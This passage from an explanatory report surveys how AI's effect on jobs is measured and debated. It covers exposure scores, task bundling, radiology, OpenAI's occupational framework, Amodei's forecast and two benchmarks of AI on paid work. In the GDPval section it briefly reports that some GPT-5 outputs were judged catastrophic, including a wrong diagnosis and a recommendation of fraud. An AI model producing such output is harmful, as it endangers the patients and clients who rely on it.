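| Occupational group | Average score | An occupation in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.069 | Electricians, 0.143 |
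| Production | 0.128 | Welders, 0.083 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.146 | Dishwashers, 0.000 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 0.341 | Radiologists, 0.483 |
| Education and library | 0.433 | Tutors, 0.526 |
| Management | 0.463 | Chief executives, 0.452 |
| Legal | 0.485 | Paralegals, 0.500 |
| Business and financial operations | 0.524 | Accountants and auditors, 0.550 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.602 | Bookkeeping clerks, 0.783 |
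| Computer and mathematical | 0.741 | Software developers, 0.868 |

The lowest-scoring groups do mostly physical work, while the highest-scoring groups spend much of their time reading, writing and calculating on a screen. The clerk with ten tasks scored 0.6, which is typical for an office job.

Scores vary a lot within occupational groups. Customer service representatives score 0.567 and data entry workers 0.833, though both do office work. Interpreters and writers score close to 0.88, far above the 0.471 average for their group, arts and media. Mathematicians are the only occupation to reach 1.000, but the database lists just 11 tasks for them, so each task's rating has a large effect on the score. Telephone operators score 0.906 even though few are left, because scores are based on the kind of work, regardless of how many people still do it.

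Exposure is concentrated in rich countries because office work is concentrated there. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined occupational scores with employment data for 141 countries and found average exposure ranging from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Women were more exposed than men in 91% of the countries compared, mostly because more of them work in offices and sales. The scores came from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which used human judgment as well as an AI model. Its researchers had 1,640 workers judge 2,861 tasks, asked experts to review the answers, and trained a model on the corrected ratings to predict scores for the remaining tasks.

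### Abilities, patents and practice

Edward Felten and colleagues (2021) started with abilities instead of tasks, using the 52 that O\*NET lists as requirements for jobs. They asked 2,000 online workers whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could be used for each ability, then weighted the answers by how much an occupation depends on that ability. Speaking and explaining got high ratings, so teachers and lawyers rank near the top, and genetic counsellors come first. The method can't distinguish explaining a test result to a worried couple from explaining a tariff to a customer, because both need the same abilities.

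Michael Webb (2020) searched the titles of AI patents for pairs of a verb and an object, and looked for similar pairs in descriptions of job tasks. The more of an occupation's tasks match, the higher its score. Wastewater treatment operators ranked first, but in the 2023 ratings by GPT-4 they score only 0.125, about as low as restaurant cooks. Steele and Cruz think this is because inventors can patent scientific and robotic equipment more easily than software built around a chatbot, which makes patent counts more informative about machines than about office work.

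A newer approach estimates which tasks AI could learn. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries a task repeatedly and gets a grade for each attempt. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had an AI model judge how well 17,951 tasks suit this kind of training. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including whether anyone can check the result objectively and whether software can easily simulate the setting.

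Data entry workers, proofreaders and payroll clerks rank highest, because their work is entirely digital and a wrong entry is easy to detect. Musicians and chief executives rank lower than in the 2023 scores, because opinions differ on what counts as a good song or a good strategy. Power plant operators and railway conductors rank higher than they did in 2023. The older test counted little of their work as exposed because they write little, but much of it is monitoring and control, which a simulator can reproduce.

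### Scores from actual use

All of these scores describe what AI might do. In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory published one, called observed exposure, that also takes into account what people do with it. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed, with or without extra software, and Anthropic saw at least 100 work-related uses of it in its samples of Claude traffic. Its value then ranges from 0.5, if people only ever use Claude as a helper, to 1, if they always hand the task over completely. Massenkoff and McCrory average the values over the whole occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take more time.

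Suppose people often use Claude for three of the clerk's eight exposed tasks, handing over one completely and getting help with the other two. If all ten of the clerk's tasks take equally long, the score on this measure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.2, a third of the clerk's half-credit score.

Computer programmers come first, with 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers reach 67%. At the other end, 30% of American workers have a score of zero, among them cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, Massenkoff and McCrory put the potential at 94% and the observed figure at 33%. (The 94% isn't comparable with the 0.741 in the table above, partly because they weight tasks by time and occupations by number of workers, while Frank and colleagues count each one equally.)

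The highest-ranked occupations on each measure have little in common:

| Score | Basis | Highest-ranked occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Abilities that machines lack | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
| Webb | AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians |
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities that AI can support | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
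| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | Tasks AI could speed up | Mathematicians, blockchain engineers |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Tasks AI could learn | Data entry workers, proofreaders |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Tasks people use Claude for | Computer programmers, customer service representatives |

Steele and Cruz compared whole rankings and found that the older ones hardly agree with each other or with the newer ones. Felten's scores and Eloundou's, which both concern what AI could do in principle, agree more closely.

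The gap between potential and use is hardest to interpret for clerical work. Massenkoff and McCrory put the potential of office and administrative jobs at 90%, but Steele and Cruz found that routine office jobs account for few of the tasks people automate with Claude or ChatGPT. Firms may not have automated this work yet, or they may have done so with tools that these records don't cover. A clerk who processes invoices with AI probably does so inside the firm's accounting software, which may run on another company's model. The data don't show which explanation is right, although it matters a great deal to clerks whether the change is still to come. Data entry and customer service are exceptions to the low recorded use, and much of the use in customer service comes from businesses that have built Claude into their own systems.

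Observed exposure also depends on ratings made in 2023. If GPT-4 rated a task as unexposed, the task scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of the tasks they saw in Claude traffic had been rated as feasible. This is good evidence for the old ratings, but a high observed score is not separate confirmation of them, because it is partly based on them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* makes the same objection to treating a score that mixes ratings with usage as independent evidence of adoption.

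One small result supports including AI use in exposure scores. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The 2023 scores alone show no such relation. However, the growth projections are also forecasts, and past ones have been only modestly accurate.

### When the rater changes

One way to update the 2023 scores is to give the same instructions to a newer model. Yin, Vu and Persico did this with three newer models in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. Northwestern University's article about the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, gives the range as 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. One model classed 3% of occupations as high risk, and another classed 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed,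 while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

These models' abilities were too similar to explain such a gap. They probably interpreted the question differently, since "half the time at equal quality" is vague to a rater that has never seen the work. Yin and her co-authors also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to estimate what AI can do.

Other comparisons are less alarming. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight AI models ranked tasks fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.87, but agreed only moderately on how high the scores should be. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink got correlations of about 0.97 between the occupational scores of their main rater and those of two other models. Their instructions to the models were more specific, which probably helped. Agreement was also easier to reach because nearly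 half the tasks score zero for being physical, and the models rarely disagree about which ones those are. An occupation's rough rank is generally more reliable than its score, and figures that depend on a cut-off, such as the share of jobs "at high risk", are the least reliable.

The 2023 ratings are out of date. Current models can take in far more than 2,000 words, search the web and operate other software. According to Frank and colleagues, the length of task that the best models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) count twelve updates to O\*NET since 2023, in which the Department of Labor added, dropped and re-rated tasks. They complain that policy research still relies on the old scores and often leaves out the limits that Eloundou and colleagues stated.

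Mouchel and colleagues told their seven models to imagine an AI agent of 2026 that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs through the worker's own account. Six of the seven rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. But they put far fewer in the software class, between 12% and 24% compared with GPT-4's 41.4%, and the average score fell from 0.348 to 0.311.

Mouchel and colleagues had also given the models news reports and research about each task, and told them to split the task into parts and base the rating on the part that takes most of the time. When the same seven models rated the tasks without this help, the average was 0.465. The instructions alone could therefore put the result a third above the 2023 level or a tenth below it, so the lower result doesn't mean that AI has become less capable.

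Some occupations' scores changed a lot. In a version that Mouchel and colleagues also adjusted to fit Claude usage, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Court reporters and paediatricians have to respond to people in real time, while paralegals and market research analysts work mainly with documents. The new ratings aren't necessarily right. Nearly a quarter of the tasks people use Claude for count as unexposed in this version, often because AI drafts the paperwork for a job whose main work is something else.

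### From a score to a number of jobs

Even a perfect exposure score would not be enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs. Suppose the clerk's four directly exposed tasks take 40% of working time and AI halves the time each one takes, saving 20% of the labour. By the formula for labour saving and demand given earlier, 100 such clerks become 89 if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and 112 if it is 1.5, although the exposure score is 0.4 in both cases.

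Exposure scores also leave out cost. A firm has to buy the software, connect it to its systems and pay someone to check the results, which may never be worth it for a task that takes one employee an hour a week. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue similarly that developers will build a training environment for a task only if the wages it could save cover the expense. They describe their index as a guide to where pressure on jobs may build up, not a forecast of employment.

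The law can require a person to do a task long after AI is able to do it. Authorising a drug refill counts as fully exposed in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. They give legal limits, specialised software and the need for human checks as general reasons why people use AI for fewer tasks than it could do. A rating of whether AI could speed up a task doesn't account for any of these.

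Adoption is hard to add to exposure scores afterwards because nobody has good figures on it. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, an article from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, points out that there are no detailed measurements of how workers use AI or what part their employers play. Researchers use exposure scores as a substitute, and the article calls these scores conjecture.

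The most basic problem is that an occupation may not be divisible into tasks. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that if it isn't, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Every score built from tasks assumes that AI can take over one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged. But the person who does the filing may also be the one who notices that a document is missing, which isn't on any task list. Lund and colleagues report that AI raters disagree most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work, where much depends on judgement and on knowing the people involved.

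The order of the tasks matters too. Lund and colleagues describe research by Mert Demirer and others that treats a job as a chain of steps, in which AI can take over several steps in a row. Two jobs might each have ten steps, five of them exposed. In one job the exposed steps are the first five, so AI can do them all and hand the work to a person once. In the other they alternate with steps that only a person can do, so the work changes hands nine times. An employer could reorganise the first job around AI much more easily, but both jobs have the same exposure score.

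## The view that AI changes jobs but removes few

Exposure scores don't measure whether an employer could take the exposed tasks out of a job. Several well-known researchers think that in most jobs, doing so would cost more than it saves. They accept that AI will do much of the work people now do on computers, but they expect most of those people to stay employed and spend their time differently. In its map of the debate, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, labels Daron Acemoglu and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor "the patient", and lists Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Anton Korinek among "the alarmed".

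### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu wrote *Messy Jobs: The Work That AI Cannot Reach* (2026) in response to forecasts like Amodei's. "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job," they write, in a passage quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Garicano summarises the argument in *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. Labour markets "price jobs, not tasks", he argues, so AI's effect on a job depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. If it costs little, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes the task and leaves the worker a narrower job. In a strong bundle, where separation costs a lot, AI helps a person who still does the whole job.

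Garicano names three things that make a bundle strong. The first is not knowing in advance which tasks a customer will need. Wu spent time at a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A routine call there could turn into a delicate complaint at any moment, and a senior manager told him that switching between AI and staff would cost too much. The second is that doing one task can make a person better at the next. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient can read the scan better. The third is responsibility. When AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it is hard to tell whose mistake caused a failure, and clients and regulators want someone they can hold to account.

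An employer can split off a task most easily when it is predictable, needs little context and produces something others can check separately. Booking flights was such a task, and employment of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. The remaining agents plan complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Some of that rise may have occurred because the lowest-paid agents left.

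Garicano also compares accountants, who interpret tax law for a particular client and sign audits, with the clerks who record transactions. The US government projects that by 2034 employment will grow 5% for accountants and auditors and fall 6% for bookkeeping and auditing clerks. Frey and Osborne had given accountants a 94% chance of automation.

However, nobody has a score for bundle strength that could be tested against later employment, so it is easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. According to the summary of Garicano's talk in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), good research on which bundles will survive is lacking. The formal version of the theory is also weaker than the book's title suggests. In Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, AI reduces the demand for workers in a weak-bundle occupation only if demand for the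 product is inelastic enough. The model has just two tasks and assumes that nobody can reassign either of them in a strong bundle.

A firm can also redraw the bundle. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice by supposing that a job's hourly wage rises with the total skill it demands. The job then costs its total skill multiplied by its total hours, and the firm pays an extra hand-off cost whenever work passes between people. Suppose a report needs two hours of data work at skill level 2 and two hours of analysis at level 3, and a hand-off costs 6. AI then takes over the data work, leaving an hour of checking at level 1:

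| | Two separate jobs | One combined job |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | (2 × 2) + (3 × 2) + 6 = 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| With AI | (1 × 1) + (3 × 2) + 6 = 13 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

Before AI, the firm saves money by employing a data worker as well as an analyst. With AI, it is cheaper to have the analyst do both jobs, so the analyst's job broadens and the data worker's disappears. Gans (2026) similarly concludes in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that bundling tasks can protect the top job while AI eliminates the less expert job that used to include the automated task.

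### More checking and supervision

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a "normal" technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't mean minor. They expect people to spend more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. Narayanan often compares this to operating a crane, where the machine does the lifting and a person controls it.

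Their main evidence comes from software engineering, where workers adopted AI agents early and few laws limit their use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the program, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility for it. Many developers never spent most of their time writing code, and estimates from earlier studies range from 9% to 61%. In a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deciding what to build and delivering it still take human time.

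That seems right, although lines of code are a poor measure of work because agents can write needlessly long programs. A 30% rise in releases from the same developers is still significant. It cuts the labour in each release by about 23%, so the number of developers will fall unless customers want more software. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because demand for software has grown enormously as it has become cheaper to produce.

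Narayanan also expects the human part of the work to grow. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose bun gets bigger as the filling shrinks. However, the human part could become a larger share of the job without taking more hours. Narayanan estimates that coding was perhaps a third of an engineer's work. If AI reduced that third to nothing, deciding and checking would grow from two-thirds of the job to all of it, even if engineers spent no more time on them.

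Checking can take a lot of time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a collection of coding sessions recorded by volunteers, in which only 44% of the code written by agents ended up in the developers' saved work. The volunteers also asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code. The volunteers may not be typical, but many professional developers also say that supervising agents is tiring.

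How long this lasts depends on how reliable agents become. In a July 2026 talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan pointed out that an agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. An employer could safely give the first agent the tasks it does well, but would have to check everything the second one did. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If reliability catches up, much of the checking will become unnecessary. People would still have to decide what to build and do any checks the law requires.

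### Slow adoption

Martha Gimbel told The New York Times that useful technology can sit unused for years, and gave digital hospital records and videoconferencing as examples. She told Charter, a publication about work, that it was unsurprising that AI had no large effect on hiring yet, because people had not been using it at work for long. She said this was no reason for workers to stop worrying, because an effect could appear in one, three or five years.

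Electricity took even longer. Steam-age factories had one big engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who only replaced that engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks AI will require a similar reorganisation, which will take decades and has barely begun even in software.

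In late 2026, 25.0% of US establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. An establishment is a single workplace, such as a shop or an office, and each counts equally regardless of its size. The share was above 60% in computing and publishing. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expected to be using AI within six months, while growth had slowed among those with fewer than ten. The share of workers whose employer uses AI is therefore probably well above a quarter. The 25.0% figure can't be compared with those from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question to cover AI in any business function.

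The same survey gives some reason to doubt that adoption will stay slow. Use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% of firms expected to use AI within the next six months. Chicago Booth Review cites research finding that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such comparisons count how many people have tried AI, not how much they use it, and that a computer used to cost a lot more than a chatbot. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

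Slow adoption affects when jobs disappear more than how many disappear. A decline over 30 years gives young people time to choose other work, but the occupation may still end up as small as it would have after five years of layoffs.

### Radiology since 2016

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

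He was largely right about the technology. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Deena Mousa's Works in Progress article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 cleared imaging products, presumably because it counts differently.

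Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs and has since withdrawn his forecast. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015, although inflation probably accounts for much of that rise. The American College of Radiology calls the radiologist shortage a "crisis", and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month.

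People who expect AI to remove few jobs usually point to the work radiologists do besides reading scans. Radiologists oversee examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and sometimes talk to patients. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of Mousa's article objected that much of the remaining time went on teaching and on procedures that many radiologists don't do, and that the total included meals. Conversations with colleagues made up just 17.8%. For a radiologist who mainly reads scans, reading could easily take up most of the working day, so the other tasks may protect the job less than the 36% figure suggests.

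The software has also been narrower than its test results imply. Most models look for a single finding in a single type of image, and about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on images from another hospital. By 2010 doctors were using an older kind of detection software to read about 74% of American mammograms, even though a study of 43 clinics had found that those using it did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. These limits help explain why radiologists are still busy, but better AI could remove them more quickly than the other reasons. Newer models can look for many conditions at once.

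Demand has also grown, partly because the population is ageing. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, doctors got results faster and ordered more scans. At one Vancouver hospital, radiologists became 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year, and none were laid off. Scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Growing demand can protect jobs as long as each extra scan needs some of a radiologist's time. In an interview with the investment bank William Blair, *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, Garicano imagined people having a full-body scan every month, with one radiologist supervising many AI agents. He acknowledged that if reading scans needed almost no human work, demand would have to grow enormously to preserve jobs.

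Regulation and liability keep a doctor involved even where the software performs well. The FDA lets developers sell a tool that assists a radiologist if it works as well as those already on the market. A tool that works alone must also recognise and reject scans it can't read properly. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Governments and insurers could relax these rules if the evidence improved. The maker of one autonomous tool that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes already agrees to cover certain damages if the software makes a mistake.

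It isn't yet known how American radiology would change if AI did most of the reading. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI at all. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar calls its use in the United States "surprisingly low". He and a colleague propose dividing the work more clearly, for example by having AI handle the first steps before a radiologist takes over. This would make the tasks bundled in a radiologist's job easier to separate.

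A Chinese company has already tried something similar. iKang runs more than 150 centres for medical check-ups, mostly for employers who pay for their staff's annual examinations. It used to have two or three radiologists at each branch. Now AI marks suspicious areas on every scan, and experienced radiologists in 16 regional centres review the whole image. The company cut its radiologists from 400 to 160 while still reading about 8 million images a year, according to Gong, Li and Liu (2026), *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. (Jin Li is also a co-author of *Messy Jobs*.)

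iKang estimates that AI halved reading time. With the number of images unchanged, that alone would reduce 400 radiologists to 200. The rest of the reduction probably came from sharing work between branches and keeping the best readers, who now earn more. iKang's radiologists had worked alone at their screens, and another doctor wrote the patient's final report, so reading was easy to separate from other work. Cheaper reading also didn't lead to more scans, probably because employers' contracts determine how many people get a check-up. The figures come from the company, but they show that a radiologist's job can be a weak bundle in one business and a strong one in another.

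### OpenAI's four paths

In April 2026 OpenAI published an attempt to consider these influences together for the whole American workforce. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorts 921 occupations, with about 148 million jobs, by asking three questions:

- Can AI do a meaningful share of the work? If not, the occupation will see less immediate change.
- If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to make up for the labour saved? If so, the occupation could grow.
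- Does the work still need a person, for legal, physical or personal reasons? If so, the occupation will reorganise, perhaps with fewer workers. If not, it has a high risk of automation.

Richmond then compares the results with how people use ChatGPT for work. The last two columns of the table show the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could affect, and the share spent on tasks for which people already use ChatGPT.

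| Path | Share of jobs | AI could affect | ChatGPT use reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Richmond presents the high use of ChatGPT in high-risk jobs as support for the framework. But use is almost as high in the jobs that could grow, so it doesn't help distinguish the two paths. Actual use as a share of potential use is higher in the jobs that could grow (31%) than in the high-risk jobs (26%). Most of the difference between the paths comes from how much AI could do in each, which ordinary exposure scores already measure.

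The answers to the other questions come from OpenAI's own models. Richmond used GPT-5.4 to assess whether each occupation needs a person, and a smaller version to estimate how much more customers would buy if the price fell by 10%. For teachers, the estimated elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.45, while Richmond cites a study of Wisconsin teachers that found 0.72. Richmond calls the estimates rough approximations and says that elasticity is the least directly observed part of the framework.

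OpenAI sells the technology and would benefit if governments believed that most jobs were safe for now. Its paper, *Modeling AI jobs transition*, also uses private data that outsiders can't check. Still, the results aren't especially reassuring, since the paths on which employment might fall cover 42% of jobs, or about 62 million people. The paper stresses that the shares are not predictions of job losses. Unemployment had so far risen most among workers on the path with the least expected change.

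Fixed lists of occupations may also become less useful as people take on each other's work. In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, 16.8% of sampled work messages from business users were about tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. A marketing manager who writes her own software with ChatGPT, for example, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four paths.

### When an agent does the whole project

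The argument about bundles is strongest when AI does one task and a person does the rest. AI agents can now take on whole projects, planning the work, doing it and testing the result. Narayanan's own team has tested agents on building an app and uploading it to Apple's App Store. If one agent does every step, it avoids the hand-offs between AI and people that make tasks hard to separate. What the agent learns in one task can also help it with the next, just as it helps a person. A bundle then protects a job only while some part of it still needs a person.

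Garicano accepts this for simple jobs. In Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person*, he predicts that workers who mainly do one task will become more productive and better paid "until their work is worth nothing". That happens once AI no longer needs supervision, much as cruise control still needs a driver but a self-driving car doesn't. He expects messy jobs to reach that point later. In the talk summarised by Markus' Academy, he called falling coordination costs the real threat to workers, because AI could then take one task after another and leave only "shells of jobs". More people could do the remaining work, so pay would fall.

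Gans finds that AI can change which tasks belong together without doing the tasks itself, by reducing the information lost when work passes from one person to another. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the broader objection that people moved into mental work when machines replaced muscle power, but it is unclear where they would go if machines took over mental work too.

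Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will still have to decide what to build and answer for the result, however capable AI agents become. Once every company can leave a decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also think that societies can use laws and professional rules to keep people responsible. Garicano adds that organisations need someone with the authority to settle conflicts, such as an electrician and a plumber needing the same wall on the same day. People more readily accept a decision they dislike if they can blame, sue or dismiss whoever made it. He thinks AI could in principle gain this kind of standing, but the courts, company registers and licensing systems that give it to people took centuries to build.

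This is a good argument that some people will remain in most organisations, but it doesn't show how many. One engineer can be responsible for the work of many agents, and iKang still had a radiologist judge every scan with 60% fewer radiologists. Amodei, whose forecasts *Messy Jobs* set out to rebut, has used a version of the same argument. Lichtenberg reports him saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". Each person would then produce ten times as much, so everyone would stay employed only if customers bought ten times as much.

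## The view that AI will take over most office work

Amodei made a much darker forecast a year before his remark about the remaining 10% of a job. He is the best-known of those who expect AI to become able to do nearly all the mental work in offices, including the deciding and checking that Narayanan and Kapoor think will stay with people. If Amodei's group is right, a strong bundle of tasks protects a job only while AI still can't do some of those tasks.

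### The forecast of May 2025

In an interview published on 28 May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That period ends in May 2030. He expected losses in fields including technology, finance, law and consulting. He gave no probability, so it would be hard to judge the forecast if unemployment reached 8%.

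The forecast's two parts, the loss of half of entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10% to 20%, are hard to reconcile. About 169 million American adults have a job or are looking for one. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and a rate of 20% about 27 million more. Murugan and colleagues put office and knowledge work, a category that includes doctors, at 61% of American employment, or roughly 99 million jobs. Even if nobody who lost a job found other work, losing half of the entry-level jobs in this category would raise unemployment to 10% only if there were 20 million of them to begin with. Reaching 20% would require 53 million entry-level jobs, more than half of all office and knowledge jobs, so the higher figure makes sense only if many experienced workers also lost their jobs.

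Many people in the AI industry expect AI to take over most office work. According to TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, nearly all insiders at the top AI companies believe that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI, first in offices and then, as robots improve, in manual work. Others in the industry disagree. Fortune (2025) placed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, on the opposite side of the debate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

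Some people outside the AI companies share Amodei's concern. Steve Bannon, a former Trump administration official and political podcast host, told Axios that AI would wipe out administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30. He offered no evidence, but he does not sell AI models. Long before he decided to join Anthropic, Anton Korinek took seriously the possibility that AI could outperform people at everything. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, have argued that AI could take over new jobs as well as existing ones. On average, the economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought such rapid progress unlikely by 2030.

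### Why AI might differ from the tractor

Amodei makes the fullest argument for the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He starts with farming. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, and threshing machines then took over parts of the job while farmers did more of the rest. Once machines did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and people went to work in factories and later in offices. The share of Americans living on farms has fallen from 90% about 250 years ago to a few percent today.

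Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same course. His argument has three main steps:

1. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, while AI is improving at most kinds of mental work at once.
2. People who lose their jobs usually move to work that machines can't do, but AI may be able to do that work too.
3. AI is improving and spreading much faster than earlier technologies, so people will have less time to adjust.

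Critics accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. He does accept that a richer economy will create new work, but he doubts that it will need people to do it.

### Two tests on paid work

Exposure scores depend on someone's judgement of a task description. Testing AI on office work shows more directly how much of it AI can do. Two groups of researchers published such tests in October 2025.

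*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. The researchers chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output, selecting those in each sector with the highest total wages and mostly computer-based work. The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to consult, and might call for a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

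For 220 of these tasks, another professional in the same occupation compared AI's work with a person's, both unlabeled. The average comparison took more than an hour. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the person 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, compared with 12.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the year before.

The professionals agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from AI. For example, xAI's model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. When other professionals looked at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker. They judged about 3% of the losses catastrophic, for example because GPT-5 had given a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Those failures made up nearly one in fifty of all its tasks, which could be far too many for a hospital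 or a bank.

The second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses whole projects. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, collected 240 projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The projects included video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and had taken people more than 6,000 hours in total. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

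The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients paid for all the projects. Nearly half of the agents' results were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and 17.6% included corrupted files. One agent delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next.

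| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Single tasks from 44 occupations | Whole freelance projects of 23 kinds |
| Sample | 220 graded tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Best result in October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so the gap can't come only from differences between models. One reason is that the tests cover different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which language models are good at producing. Many of the freelance projects required an agent to look at a drawing or play a game to see whether it worked, and agents did this badly. They succeeded on only a few projects, mostly ones involving sound, images, report writing or simple code.

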